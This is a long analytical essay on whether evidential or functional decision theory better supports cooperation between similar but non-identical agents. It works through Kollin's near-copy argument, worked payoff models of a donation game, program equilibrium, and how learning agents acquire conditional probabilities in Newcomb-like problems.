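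Some supporters of other theories question whether EDT is well defined. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* starts from CDT because CDT "is defined in a way that EDT is not", since people still argue about what a follower of EDT would do in various situations. Hebbar is unsure whether EDT is specified well enough to determine what an agent should do in one of its best-known test cases. The answer may depend on whether the agent knows her own algorithm and which part of it she identifies with.

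Treutlein adds the practical difficulty that an agent may have to make choices while she is still working out her conditional credences. EDT's formula takes Cr(w | a) as given, but an agent with limited time has only a provisional estimate and must decide whether to act on it or keep thinking. The formula includes no rule for when the estimate is good enough to use.

So EDT does move much of the problem into the credence function, but I think the move still gains something. Given a credence function, a utility function and acts of positive probability, EDT assigns a definite value to every act. FDT needs a graph of what depends on the algorithm's output in addition to both functions. Agents also need credences for many purposes besides acausal cooperation, so there are accepted standards for criticising them. Credences should fit the evidence, be consistent with one another, and be similar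 in similar cases. Nobody has comparable standards for what would be true if an algorithm returned something that it doesn't return.

Oesterheld and DiGiovanni, for example, disagree about whether we correlate mostly with agents who share our values. Both can state this as a disagreement about the size of certain conditional probabilities, and each can give reasons that the other recognises as relevant. In the counterfactual formulation, they would first have to agree on what it means for a distant agent's algorithm to differ because theirs did. EDT's formula works with either answer, so it won't help a reader who shares neither set of intuitions decide which of them is right.

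## Estimating the dependence when the agents are similar but not identical

The agents relevant to ECL are near-copies at best. Kollin's *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners’ Dilemma* (September 2022) argues that the counterfactual variant of FDT defects against a near-copy, while the evidential variant can cooperate.

### Why following the same theory is not enough

Kollin states the argument in terms of updateless decision theory and thinks it also applies to FDT. Both variants add up the same utilities and differ only in whether they weight each outcome by a logical counterfactual or a conditional probability.

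To draw a graph of what depends on what, Kollin has to decide what counts as one algorithm, and treats a decision theory as a possibly infinite table that lists an act for every situation. The statement that the theory has this whole table is a single node in the graph. If two agents implement the ideal theory exactly, both their acts depend on that node, so they cooperate.

Real agents lack the time and computing power to do this. They might estimate expected utilities from random samples, or use rules of thumb when planning becomes too hard. Two agents will probably take different shortcuts, so their tables will differ somewhere, and two tables that differ in even one entry are different logical statements. The graph now needs a node for the ideal theory and one for each agent's approximation. Kollin draws arrows from the ideal to both approximations, because each agent starts from the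 ideal and simplifies it, but admits to having no great argument for these arrows. Kollin also assumes that the two approximations are independent given the ideal.

An agent using the counterfactual variant sets the output of the algorithm she actually runs, her approximation of the ideal theory. No arrow leads from her approximation to the other agent's, so the other agent's choice stays fixed and she does better by defecting. An agent using the evidential variant cuts no arrows. If her approximation returns "cooperate", the ideal theory probably does too, and so the other agent's approximation probably does. She cooperates if this evidence is strong enough.

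A defender of the counterfactual variant could answer that the two agents might happen to use the same approximation. Kollin accepts this in principle, but thinks the chance is too small to matter because there are so many ways to approximate a theory, probably infinitely many. A 0.1% chance would be enough in the twin dilemma, but even that looks optimistic if the two tables have to agree in every entry.

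Kollin compares the problem to a version of CDT in which agents regard any exact physical duplicate as themselves. Such an agent would cooperate with a perfect duplicate, but not if the duplicate's room were a slightly different colour. Few people would count this as a success for CDT. Kollin thinks the counterfactual variant's success with exact copies is arguably of the same kind, though algorithms match somewhat more often than physical duplicates do because they leave out most physical detail.

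The evidential variant doesn't guarantee cooperation either. Agents with little intelligence or computing power may approximate it so badly that they overlook the correlation. Kollin even suggests viewing CDT as a rough approximation of EDT, since tracking every correlation takes a lot of effort and considering only causal effects usually leads to the same choice.

### The argument in numbers

Kollin gives no figures, but a simple model of the donation game shows how large the effect could be. Suppose the ideal theory has a verdict on the game, either "cooperate" or "defect", and each of the twenty players independently matches it with probability a. Let v be the player's credence that the verdict is "cooperate". As before, p and q are the probabilities that any given other player cooperates if she cooperates and if she defects, respectively.

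If she has no idea what the verdict is, v is 0.5. Two players make the same choice if both match the verdict or both miss it, so

p = a² + (1 − a)², q = 2a(1 − a), p − q = (2a − 1)².

At a = 0.9 the difference is 0.64, far above the 5/38 that cooperation requires. It exceeds 5/38 whenever a is greater than about 0.68, so players who get the ideal verdict right only seven times in ten would still have reason to cooperate under EDT.

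For other values of v, the difference is

p − q = v(1 − v)(2a − 1)² / [c(1 − c)],

where c = va + (1 − v)(1 − a) is the probability that any one player cooperates. The table gives expected payoffs under EDT for four cases.

| v | a | p | q | Cooperating | Defecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.18 | $31.16 | $11.84 |
| 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.46 | $20.71 | $22.29 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.83 | $34.17 | $36.67 |
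| 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.81 | $36.08 | $35.59 |

Under the counterfactual variant, defecting is worth $5 more in every row, even at a = 0.999, where any two players make the same choice 99.8% of the time.

In the third row, however, EDT also recommends defecting. The player is 99% sure that the ideal verdict is to cooperate, so she expects most of the others to cooperate whatever she does. If she defects, the most likely explanation is her own mistake, which is little evidence about what the others will do. The difference between p and q falls to 0.07. At this level of accuracy, EDT stops recommending cooperation once she is more than about 97.8% sure of the verdict. If she were certain of it, the verdict would screen off the others' choices from hers and the difference would be zero. Kollin lists the absence of screening off as a condition for evidential cooperation, along with enough similarity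 between the agents and enough symmetry in the game.

Higher stakes make this less of a problem. With the payoffs of the twin dilemma, a difference of 0.07 is more than enough. Greater accuracy also helps, as the last row shows, because a more accurate player is less likely to have defected through her own error.

The model also leaves out the further calculation a player does when she works through the table, because it treats each player's choice as a noisy copy of the verdict. The others may be doing the same calculation, so while she is unsure how it will come out, its result is evidence about what they will conclude. A modeller therefore has to specify which steps of the reasoning the player has already finished when she looks up p and q, as well as how similar the agents are.

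### Whether a close approximation is enough

In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares describe an FDT agent who expects her twin to choose as she does because the twin runs "(a close approximation of) my algorithm". Kollin replies that they never explain why a close approximation would be enough. Elsewhere in the paper, Levinstein and Soares say that if a predictor runs a decent but imperfect approximation of the agent, the predictor's output and the agent's should still vary together in the situations the agent imagines. But they present this as a requirement for a finished theory, and say that no full theory of similarity between functions exists yet.

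Their requirement is more plausible for predictors than for twins. Kollin considers a predictor in Newcomb's problem who approximates the agent's own approximation. The prediction is then downstream of the algorithm that the agent runs, so even the counterfactual variant has a good case for taking one box. A twin in another room isn't modelling the agent. Both are approximating the same third thing, so neither approximation is upstream of the other. If one agent did derive her approximation from the other's, an arrow would connect them, and Kollin allows that two followers of the counterfactual variant might then cooperate. But the arrow would run only one way, so the agent who derived her approximation would need some other reason to cooperate.

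Levinstein and Soares also give two examples that show why reliable agreement isn't enough to establish dependence. In one, Death learns where the agent will be from an appointment book, so he doesn't need to understand her algorithm. They hold that if she thinks the book is reliable, its contents depend on how her decision procedure behaves. In the other, 99% of blue-eyed people take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, and the predictor goes by eye colour alone. A blue-eyed FDT agent who knows this sees no dependence and takes both boxes. Both forecasts are reliable, but only the book's contents depend on what the agent decides. A distant near-copy falls between these cases. The two agents agree because of how they reason, unlike people who share an eye colour, but nothing about the near-copy derives from the agent's decision.

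In a footnote, they add that an agent can partly infer such dependencies from her conditional probabilities, since FDT uses Pearl's kind of causal graph. This would give a functional agent a usable estimate for near-copies, but it would be the same estimate the evidential agent uses. The graph would again serve only to discard correlations like the one with eye colour.

*Dissolving confusion around functional decision theory* proposes a graded notion of dependence, in which a prediction depends on an agent to the extent that it relies on correlations that choosing the agent's source code wouldn't disrupt. This works well for a predictor who reads the code, because different code leads her to a different prediction, but it works badly for ECL. A distant near-copy never reads the agent's code, so replacing that code wouldn't change what the near-copy does, and the correlation between them would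 break. Preserving the correlation requires assuming that the near-copy's code changes too, but the definition was meant to settle whether to assume that.

### Sharing only part of an algorithm

Two agents may not need to share a whole decision theory. Kollin discusses Oesterheld's suggestion that agents might follow the ideal decision theory exactly on easy problems, such as those requiring less than a certain amount of computation, and approximate it only on hard ones. A standard prisoner's dilemma could well be easy. The part of the ideal theory that covers easy problems would then be a node with arrows to both agents' acts, and followers of the counterfactual variant would cooperate.

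Kollin thinks this is nearly as fragile as before. The two agents have to draw the line between easy and hard problems in exactly the same place, because each part of the theory is again a table, and tables that differ by one situation are different statements. They also have to be confident that they have done so, and an agent with more computing power would presumably follow the ideal in more situations and so draw the line elsewhere. Giving every situation its own node might be an obvious way for the agents to coordinate, but Kollin doubts that this is straightforward if situations vary continuously or if the agents can't describe them in full detail. Dividing a complicated problem into simple parts brings back the same difficulty, since both agents would have to divide it in the same way.

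Some of this fragility comes from Kollin's decision to treat a whole table as one node. If two agents both work out exactly what the ideal theory recommends in this one game, it seems odd that they would fail to cooperate because they would handle some unrelated problem differently. Soares uses a much smaller unit in *Notes on "Can you control the past"*, his comments on an essay by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. He argues that cooperation in a one-off dilemma requires both agents to contain the same decision algorithm, which is only a small part of a mind. If Soares and Carlsmith each had to draw a picture to make a child laugh, with a bonus for identical pictures, they would probably fail to match, because too many personal details would affect the drawings. But if they faced a stag hunt, a game in which both do best by hunting a stag together but neither can catch one alone, each could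 recognise the game and do the same short calculation. Soares says this calculation controls what both of them do, and that neither of them controls the other.

This is a good answer to Kollin for simple games between agents who have settled on a method, but Soares concedes that it applies less well to people who haven't. Someone still torn between CDT and a logical decision theory tends to use messy heuristics that depend on her personality and on arguments she has just heard, so her decision algorithm includes much more of her mind. Most people considering ECL are probably in this position. They also have to judge what distant agents value and how much to do for them, which takes more than a short calculation.

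Kollin adds that even ideal agents may face different problems, because the players in a real dilemma rarely value the outcomes exactly the same way. An agent could get around this by choosing as if she didn't yet know which player she was, but Kollin expects asymmetry to make cooperation harder under both variants when the agents are only approximating.

### Splitting partial agreement into cases

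Soares also argues against treating imperfect agreement as a separate problem, because any decision problem can be divided into a case in which the predictor reasons accurately about the agent and a case in which she doesn't. CDT, EDT and logical decision theories all combine the two cases in the same way, so anyone who disagrees with a logical decision theorist has to disagree about the case of perfect accuracy. For example, a predictor who has a 95% chance of reasoning correctly, and otherwise guesses as if by tossing a coin, is right 97.5% of the time. The agent can treat her as perfect in 95% of cases and irrelevant in the rest.

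This does restore cooperation in the donation game. Suppose that a player who matches the ideal verdict 90% of the time works it out exactly 80% of the time and otherwise tosses a coin. The chance that she and another player both work it out is then 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. When both do, a functional agent can say that the same calculation produces both choices. By cooperating, she expects to gain 38 × 0.64 = $24.32 from the others, which is more than the $5 she gives up.

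Her answer also doesn't change as she becomes more certain of the verdict. At v = 0.99 she still supposes that the shared calculation comes out differently, and in 64% of cases the other player's choice changes with it, so she cooperates where EDT defects. Kollin is right that the counterfactual variant is sensitive to small differences between algorithms, but the evidential variant is sensitive to how much the agent already knows about the verdict. If the agents share an exact calculation some of the time, the functional formulation has the advantage here.

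The same probabilities can also arise when no player works out the verdict exactly. Each might estimate the value of both options with small errors of her own and match the ideal 90% of the time. No two players then carry out the same calculation, so on a strict reading the functional agent's choice has no effect on anyone else's, and she defects. EDT gives the same advice under both descriptions because p and q are the same. To apply the counterfactual variant, we have to know which description is right, and nobody can check this for distant agents.

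Carlsmith raises a similar doubt in reply to Soares. A predictor could be right by luck, so what matters seems to be whether her prediction is sensitive to the agent's choice. Carlsmith also doubts that a predictor who is accurate some percentage of the time is always equivalent to one who is infallible in some cases and something else in the others. Soares agrees on both points but maintains that the equivalence holds in most simple problems. Applying the argument from cases to a near-copy would therefore require sorting the cases by whether the near-copy's choice depends on the agent's, and the argument assumes that one already knows how to do this.

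### Supposing that one is the ideal agent

Another proposal, which Kollin credits to Lukas Finnveden, uses the arrows from the ideal theory to its approximations. An agent may not know what the ideal theory recommends, but she knows that the other agent is trying to follow it. If she reasons as if she were the ideal agent, her choice has a partial effect on the other's, in proportion to how accurate the other's approximation is. In the donation game with a = 0.9, cooperating would be worth 38 × 0.9 = $34.20 and defecting 5 + 38 × 0.1 = $8.80. She would cooperate if a were above about 0.57, no matter how sure she already was of the verdict.

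*Cheating Death in Damascus* contains a rough precedent. In a problem called Murder Lesion, a brain lesion influences whether people shoot a despot and also makes them miss. Levinstein and Soares point out that a lesion can't change what FDT recommends for given inputs, because that is a fixed mathematical fact. They therefore separate FDT's recommendation from the algorithm the agent actually uses. With some probability the agent's wiring determines what she does, and otherwise her algorithm returns whatever FDT recommends. To calculate what FDT should recommend, they intervene on the recommendation, which is upstream of the agent's actual algorithm. If the same graph included two agents who each follow FDT imperfectly, changing the recommendation would change what both tend to do.

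The precedent only partly applies, because their agent follows FDT's exact recommendation whenever her wiring doesn't override it, while Kollin's agents may never compute that recommendation. The recommendation also depends on the agent's probabilities and graph, so two agents who follow FDT perfectly but start from different beliefs evaluate the function on different inputs. A single node for "what FDT recommends" therefore already ignores some of the differences that worry Kollin.

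Kollin asks whether an agent who reasons as if she were the ideal really affects anyone. If she doesn't, she is only pretending to, and it's unclear why she wouldn't defect. Kollin then considers two possible opponents.

If only she reasons this way, she imagines an ideal agent playing against an ordinary approximator. The ideal agent seems able to make the approximator cooperate, since the approximator's choice depends on the ideal theory. But the approximator can't affect the ideal agent, so he defects. Kollin concludes that the two players face different problems, and that the ideal agent's answer to her problem doesn't determine how the approximator answers his.

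If both agents reason this way and know that they both do, each expects the other to imagine a game between two ideal agents and therefore to cooperate, since ideal agents cooperate with each other. Each then sees a chance to defect against an agent that mistakenly believes it is ideal, so both defect.

Both arguments treat playing against the ideal agent and playing against an approximator as separate problems that could have different answers. Someone who thought the same reasoning answered both would reject the step at which each player sees a chance to exploit the other. Kollin is cautious and says that a proper formalisation might show whether the effect is real. Nobody seems to have provided one, so the proposal gives the desired answer only if we may suppose that an algorithm no one is running gave a different output.

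A commenter on Kollin's post thinks Kollin takes the rules for logical nodes too seriously. The commenter argues that people add these nodes to a causal model to predict what happens when they make decisions, so they can draw them in whatever way is useful, and agents with different concerns can draw them differently. A modeller could then include one node for how people of a certain kind reason about donation games, with arrows to everyone who reasons that way. This seems like sensible modelling advice, and it removes the requirement that the agents be identical. But the modeller still has to decide how strongly the node influences each agent. The natural way to do that is to estimate how often agents who reason alike make the same choice, which is a question about correlation.

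### Different programs that provably do the same thing

In an online debate about FDT in 2026, one commenter derives cooperation between two different programs without using statistics. An agent sits in a red room and her twin in a blue one. She runs in the programming language C, and her twin runs in c, an invented language identical to C except that upper-case and lower-case letters have swapped meanings. She first assumes that FDT cooperates in her situation. If she swaps "red" and "blue" throughout the steps by which FDT reaches that result, every step remains valid, so FDT also cooperates in the blue room. She can then prove that translating a program from C to c never changes its behaviour, so her twin cooperates. The same reasoning shows that if FDT defects in her situation, her twin defects. The only possible outcomes are therefore that both cooperate or both defect, so she cooperates.

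This shows that the functional formulation doesn't require identical code. It also handles Kollin's example of rooms of different colours. But the proof works because the two programs behave the same way once one relabels the rooms and letters. If the agent estimates expected utilities from one set of random samples and her twin from another, relabelling won't turn her calculation into his. She might be able to prove that their answers usually agree, but then she would have to reason from a probability.

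Researchers on program equilibrium have studied a similar problem, in games where each player submits a program that can read the other's code. An early design cooperates only if the two programs are identical, so a single extra space can prevent cooperation. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* cites later work by Mihály Barasz and colleagues on programs that can cooperate even though their code differs, and by Andrew Critch on extending this to programs with limited resources. Daniel Filan, the host of the podcast AXRP, describes a cruder method in the episode *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026). He recalls a tournament in which many entrants cooperated if they found a string in the opponent's code that on its own meant "I will cooperate with you". Filan says that this doesn't quite make sense if you think hard about it, but that such checks can be valuable for a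 program that can't analyse its opponent in depth. All of these methods require access to the other program's code, which participants in ECL don't have.

*Pragmatic FDT* requires only a probable match in the behaviour that matters to the decision, not a proof of one. Two negotiators from the same culture might match only in how they respond to a low offer, and that is enough if the decision concerns low offers. This removes Kollin's requirement that whole tables agree. But an agent who can't inspect how the other works has to infer the match from observed agreement, much as a follower of EDT would.

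Functional decision theory can restore cooperation without using correlation through a proof of equivalence or an exactly shared calculation, but both require the agents to have some exact piece of reasoning in common. The functional replies that cover looser similarity either don't specify how strong it is or estimate its strength from how often the agents agree.

### What the evidential estimate depends on

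A follower of EDT still has to estimate p and q. The model above could supply them because it assumed that both agents were aiming at the same ideal and that someone knew how often they reached it. Kollin considers agents that don't meet these assumptions. Two developers might each give an AI system some basic principles, and the systems might then grow more capable and perhaps modify themselves before they play a game. Small differences between the principles, or accidents along the way, could leave little correlation between the systems' choices. Kollin accepts that two such systems might defect even if both were approaching the evidential variant, but doesn't think this favors the counterfactual variant, whose logical effects would be even more doubtful. Agents might also converge as they become more sophisticated, which would raise the correlation again.

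Shared guidelines for approximating a theory would also raise the dependence between agents. Kollin thinks they would help the evidential variant more, because it benefits from any increase in similarity, while the counterfactual variant needs guidelines precise enough to give two agents the same algorithm. An agent with more computing power would have to give up some accuracy to follow guidelines written for a weaker one.

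These estimates are easy to get wrong. In the comments on *Conditions for superrationality-motivated cooperation*, one participant suspects that many people underestimate how fragile the links between agents' decisions are. A sceptic elsewhere online imagines a machine that copies a person but deletes a random 0.001% of the neurons, and asks how the person, knowing that she is the original, could calculate p and q even in principle.

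She could start by estimating the chance that the missing neurons change the copy's choice. If she puts it at 2% whichever option she picks, then p is 0.98 and q is 0.02, however sure she is of what she will do. The 2% is a guess, but research on brain damage could improve it. Agents who merely aim at the same ideal are harder to assess, because p and q also depend on how much she already knows about the ideal verdict, as in the donation game. Nearly all the agents in ECL are of this second kind, since they developed separately from her.

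## Whether a learning agent can acquire the right conditional probabilities

An agent who doesn't know p and q may be able to learn them by playing the same kind of game many times and recording what she did and what she got. From these records, she can estimate how often the other player cooperates when she does and when she doesn't. EDT looks well suited to such an agent because ordinary statistical learning produces the conditional probabilities that EDT uses, but those probabilities depend heavily on how she experiments.

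### Repeating what has paid well

A Bayesian predictor assigns probabilities to its next observation, given everything it has observed and done so far. To follow EDT, it only has to take the probabilities of outcomes given each available act, which it already calculates, and weight them by utility.

A learner can do without even this much machinery. Oesterheld (2018), in *Doing what has worked well in the past*, considers one that follows the law of effect. Faced with a Newcomb-like problem, it does whatever has led to high rewards in past problems of a similar structure. Oesterheld shows that this amounts to following EDT. If the learner has done act a on n occasions, its average reward for a is

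(sum of the rewards it received after doing a) / n.

When the occasions are many and similar, this average approaches the expected reward given a, which is what EDT maximises. Oesterheld calls the result trivial to prove but useful, because this description of EDT often surprises people and because it helps predict how simple AI systems behave in Newcomb-like problems. The learner doesn't need to know what it would have received for a different act, and it couldn't check such a claim, since its record contains only the rewards for what it did.

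*Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) assumes that the agent already has an accurate model, so it doesn't study learning, but its results show what a learner would need to find out. The agent acts many times in an environment whose hidden state may influence both her acts and her observations. In Newcomb's problem, the hidden state is whether the opaque box is full. Unlike a causal agent, an evidential agent treats her act as evidence about the hidden state.

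If a modeller removes the hidden state and treats the contents of the box as random when the agent opens it, the probability of each act, and of each outcome given each act, stays the same. Everitt and colleagues show that the evidential agent's choices also stay the same, while the causal agent now makes the same choices as she does. An evidential agent can therefore work entirely from acts and observations, whereas a causal agent also needs to know which uncertainty belongs in the hidden state. Everitt and colleagues say that a general principle for deciding this is still an open question.

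When an agent acts repeatedly, EDT can condition on her next act alone or on her whole future policy, and the two can lead to different decisions. In one example, a parasite makes people more inclined to pet kittens, and a doctor can detect and remove it. An agent who conditions on her policy plans not to pet any kitten she meets, takes this as evidence that she is healthy, and skips the doctor. An agent who conditions only on her next act goes to the doctor. Everitt and colleagues conclude that neither CDT nor EDT is the final answer. They also note that their causal graphs leave out the logical connection between an agent and an opponent with the same source code.

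### Twins who explore

To compare two acts, a learner has to try both. Suppose the twins play their dilemma repeatedly, and each usually cooperates but defects 10% of the time to explore. What they learn depends on whether they explore at the same time.

| | Average payoff of cooperating | Average payoff of defecting |
|---|---|---|
| **They explore independently** | 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000 | 0.9 × $1,001,000 + 0.1 × $1,000 = $901,000 |
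| **They explore together** | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |

Twins who apply the same rule to accurate records learn different behavior depending on how they explore. Those who explore independently find that defecting pays $1,000 more, so they learn to defect, while those who explore together learn to cooperate.

Independent exploration works like a randomised experiment. When a private random draw makes an agent defect against her twin, her defection is no evidence about what the twin is doing. She therefore measures only the causal effect of defecting, and EDT based on those measurements gives the same advice as CDT. But she needs to know what her twin does when she defects deliberately, and random defections don't show that. She could keep separate averages for deliberate and random acts, though if deliberation has always led her to cooperate, she has no data on deliberate defection.

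The twins need to share only some of their exploration. Suppose a single random draw determines what both do in a fraction k of rounds, and each has her own draw in the rest. Then p − q = k, so cooperating pays better if k is above 0.001. With k = 0.01, the twins average $901,000 from cooperating and $892,000 from defecting. In the donation game, the threshold for k is 0.13.

Such differences can take a long time to detect. If the twins explore independently, the payoff of a single defection has a standard deviation of $300,000. A twin would have to defect 90,000 times, over about 900,000 rounds, before the standard error of her average payoff from defecting fell to $1,000, the size of the difference she is looking for.

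Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, prove a more general result about programs that estimate the expected reward of each act, usually choose the act with the highest estimate, and sometimes explore. Such a program's rewards can depend directly on its policy, which here means the probabilities with which it chooses each act. They show that if the program keeps exploring, it can settle only on a ratifiable policy, one that chooses only acts that are best given that policy.

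In their version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor knows the probability that the program will take only the opaque box, but doesn't foresee its random draw. The opaque box contains 10 with that probability, and the other box always contains 5. Taking both boxes adds 5 under any policy, so the only ratifiable policy is always to take both, which earns 5. Always taking only the opaque box would earn 10, but a program could settle on that policy only if it stopped exploring.

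The same result applies when an agent plays a symmetric game against a twin, an opponent with the same policy. A policy is then ratifiable exactly when it forms a Nash equilibrium with itself, meaning that neither player would gain by changing strategy alone, and in the prisoner's dilemma the only such policy is defection.

All this assumes the other party doesn't foresee the learner's random draws. In most versions of Newcomb's problem, the predictor foresees the act itself with some fixed accuracy, and the agent can't randomise unpredictably. Bell and colleagues note that this version is an ordinary learning problem, in which a standard learner should learn to take one box if the predictor is accurate enough. They consider their own version more realistic for AI, because a program can act pseudo-randomly even if others can work out its probabilities from its source code.

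A program that never settles on one choice might still take one box nearly all the time. While it mostly takes one box, it finds by exploring that two boxes pay 15, so it switches. The predictor then leaves the opaque box empty, so two boxes pay only 5. Once the average payoff for two-boxing falls below 10, the program switches back. The conditions that Bell and colleagues derive for long-run frequencies don't rule this out.

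A learning agent can also assign values to whole policies. Bell and colleagues cite earlier work showing that such learners converge on the policy with the highest evidential expected utility among those they consider. If both twins always have the same policy and cooperate with probability x, each earns 1,000 + 999,000x dollars on average, even if their random draws are independent. The best policy is x = 1, so they learn to cooperate, but only if they change policies at the same time. If each tries out policies on her own, defecting looks better again.

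### Learning without counterfactual rewards

Theories of learning often judge an agent by its regret, which compares the rewards it received with those that other choices would have brought. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) gives an example in which low regret is impossible. One option pays 0.5. The other pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option, and 0 otherwise. Whichever option the agent takes, the other would have paid more, even though the second pays nothing whenever the agent chooses it.

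Oesterheld and colleagues therefore define only the rewards that an agent actually receives. Their agent faces a long series of decisions, and each time it chooses an option and estimates its reward. It also considers a set of hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent must meet two conditions:

- In the long run, its estimates must not be higher than its rewards on average.
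- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must keep testing it by following its recommendations. It can go on rejecting the hypothesis only if the rewards in these tests fall further and further short of the promises in total.

One can build such an agent by holding an auction among hypotheses for each decision. The highest bidder makes the choice, pays its bid and receives the reward, so hypotheses that repeatedly bid more than they earn run out of money. Every hypothesis also receives a small allowance, which lets it bid again later.

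In Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, the hypothesis "take one box and get a million" is correct whenever the agent acts on it. The agent can therefore reject it only finitely often, so its estimates of its reward must nearly always be at least a million. Since these estimates can't exceed its rewards on average, it must also earn a million on average, which it can do only by taking one box. Oesterheld and colleagues say that their agents generally choose what EDT recommends in such problems, although the agents aren't built to maximise expected utility. The same argument works for two exact copies that always choose alike, because the hypothesis "cooperate and get a million" is then correct whenever an agent acts on it.

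If the two players are different programs, the theory allows cooperation but doesn't guarantee it. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that such agents can come arbitrarily close to any pattern of play that gives each player more than it could secure against the worst possible opponent. Mutual cooperation meets this condition, so the agents can learn to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma even though each considers only the current round. They can also learn to both defect in 99% of rounds and both cooperate in the other 1%, because that pattern meets the condition too.

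Cooperation again depends on when the agents experiment. Suppose that both mostly cooperate, and that one agent tests a hypothesis that recommends defecting and predicts a slightly higher payoff than the agent currently expects. If the other agent is as likely to cooperate during these tests as at other times, defecting pays $1,000 more than cooperating, so the prediction holds and the first agent has to take the hypothesis seriously. To sustain cooperation, the other agent must be at least 0.1 percentage points more likely to defect during the tests than at other times. The theorem shows that agents whose tests coincide in this way exist, but gives no reason to expect this of two agents that developed separately.

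### Agents who always act alike

Twins who never explore have a different problem. As Oesterheld pointed out, agents who always make the same choice show no correlation in their observed frequencies. Suppose that both twins have cooperated in a thousand rounds, and that one of them considers two hypotheses:

- Her twin always reaches the same decision as she does.
- Her twin cooperates whatever she decides.

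Both hypotheses predict the record perfectly, so Bayes' rule leaves their probabilities unchanged. If she initially gave the first a probability of w and the second 1 − w, she will still do so after a million rounds. Then p is 1 and q is 1 − w, so the difference between them is w, her prior probability for the first hypothesis. She should cooperate if w is above 0.001, or above 0.13 if she has the same beliefs about each of the other players in the donation game.

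She could test the hypotheses by deliberately defecting once, but this would cost her $999,000 if the first hypothesis is true. If she instead let a private random draw decide whether she defects, she would learn nothing about that hypothesis from defecting.

More data can also weaken a dependence the agent started with. In a comment on *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, an online conversation between researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Open Philanthropy, a reader imagines an election with two candidates and ten voters. All the voters have the same chance of choosing the first candidate, which is equally likely to be 40% or 60%. A voter should think it 52% likely that any other voter chooses the first candidate if she does so herself, and 48% likely if she chooses the second.

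Suppose she first watches ten similar people vote, and eight choose the first candidate. She becomes 92% sure that the chance is 60%, and the difference between the two conditional probabilities falls from 4 percentage points to about 1.2. With enough data the difference disappears, because her vote was evidence only about a shared tendency that she now knows. With exact copies the difference remains, because they also match when they depart from their usual tendency.

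### Priors that favour similar agents

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) tries to explain why an agent should expect such dependence. A standard Bayesian learner has hypotheses about its environment and treats its own policy as separate from it. The agents in this paper have hypotheses about whole universes that include themselves, and they predict their own acts as well as their observations. An act can then be evidence about what other agents do. Meulemans and colleagues argue that this leads the agents to reason evidentially and allows them to cooperate with identical copies.

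Meulemans and colleagues use a form of Occam's razor as their prior, which gives more probability to universes that shorter programs can describe. If two agents are similar, a description of one can reuse much of the description of the other, so a universe with similar agents is simpler, and more probable, than an otherwise comparable universe with dissimilar ones. Meulemans and colleagues prove that under this prior, an agent's policy always carries some information about its environment, which may include other agents.

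This is a principled reason to expect some dependence before seeing any data. But the proof shows only that the amount of information is greater than zero, not that p − q is above 0.13 or even 0.001. An agent considering ECL also can't tell from the proof whether her choice is informative about agents with different values or mostly about those who share hers.

Meulemans and colleagues' results about what these agents learn require each agent's hypotheses to include the truth, a condition called a grain of truth. This condition is hard to meet when agents model each other. If we add Alice's policy to Bob's hypotheses, Bob's policy may change, so Alice needs a new hypothesis about Bob, which may change her policy. Meulemans and colleagues avoid this loop by constructing a predictor that can model universes whose inhabitants use the same predictor.

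Given a grain of truth, the agents' predictions converge to the true probabilities, and their behaviour approaches what Meulemans and colleagues call a subjective embedded equilibrium. In this equilibrium, each agent does what is best according to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its acts relate to those of others. These beliefs can still be wrong about acts that the agent no longer performs. If each twin believes the other will defect whatever she does, both defect. Each then predicts the other's defection correctly, but neither sees any evidence of how the other acts when she herself cooperates. Meulemans and colleagues also define an embedded equilibrium, which uses the true similarities between agents, but prove convergence to it only under additional conditions.

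In ECL, nobody gets feedback from the distant agents. An overseer could reward a program according to her estimate of how much good it did, but the program would then learn whatever she assumed. In *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, Oesterheld (2019) distinguishes the decision theory an agent uses to maximise its reward from the one its overseer uses to calculate the expected utility of its act. An overseer who thinks that distant agents' choices correlate with the program's would reward it more for cooperating if she conditioned on its act than if she considered only the act's effects. Neither reward would contain new evidence about the distant agents.

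### Predictors who know no more than the agent

Abram Demski expects EDT agents to learn to act like CDT agents in many cases, even when they get plenty of feedback. In *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, Demski says that an EDT agent in Newcomb's problem might take one box at first, because a preference for simple hypotheses could lead it to believe that its acts correlate with similar things elsewhere. With experience, the agent learns to take one box if the predictor knows its act better than it does. Otherwise, the agent's self-knowledge screens off its act from the prediction, and it learns to take both boxes.

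For example, an agent might have two equally common moods that she can tell apart. In a modest mood she takes one box 99% of the time, and in a greedy mood she takes both 99% of the time. The predictor puts the million in the opaque box whenever she is in a modest mood. Over all rounds, she averages $990,000 when she takes one box and $11,000 when she takes both.

But if she keeps a separate record for each mood, she learns to take both boxes. In a modest mood the opaque box is always full, so taking one box pays $1,000,000 and taking both pays $1,001,000. In a greedy mood it is always empty, and taking both again pays $1,000 more. This reasoning resembles the tickle defence of EDT, which holds that an agent who is aware of her inclinations gets no further evidence from acting on them. If the predictor also foresaw her exceptions, however, taking both in a modest mood would pay only $1,000,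 and she would learn to take one.

Demski thinks that CDT agents would learn the same behaviour, although this requires possibly contentious assumptions about how they learn causal relationships. If a predictor always knows better than the agent, the agent can't show by experiment that its act doesn't cause the prediction.

Self-knowledge of this kind is hard to avoid. A perfect Bayesian reasoner that can read its own source code already knows what it will do. Demski and Scott Garrabrant warn in *Embedded Agency* (2019) that agents with more realistic limits may have the same problem.

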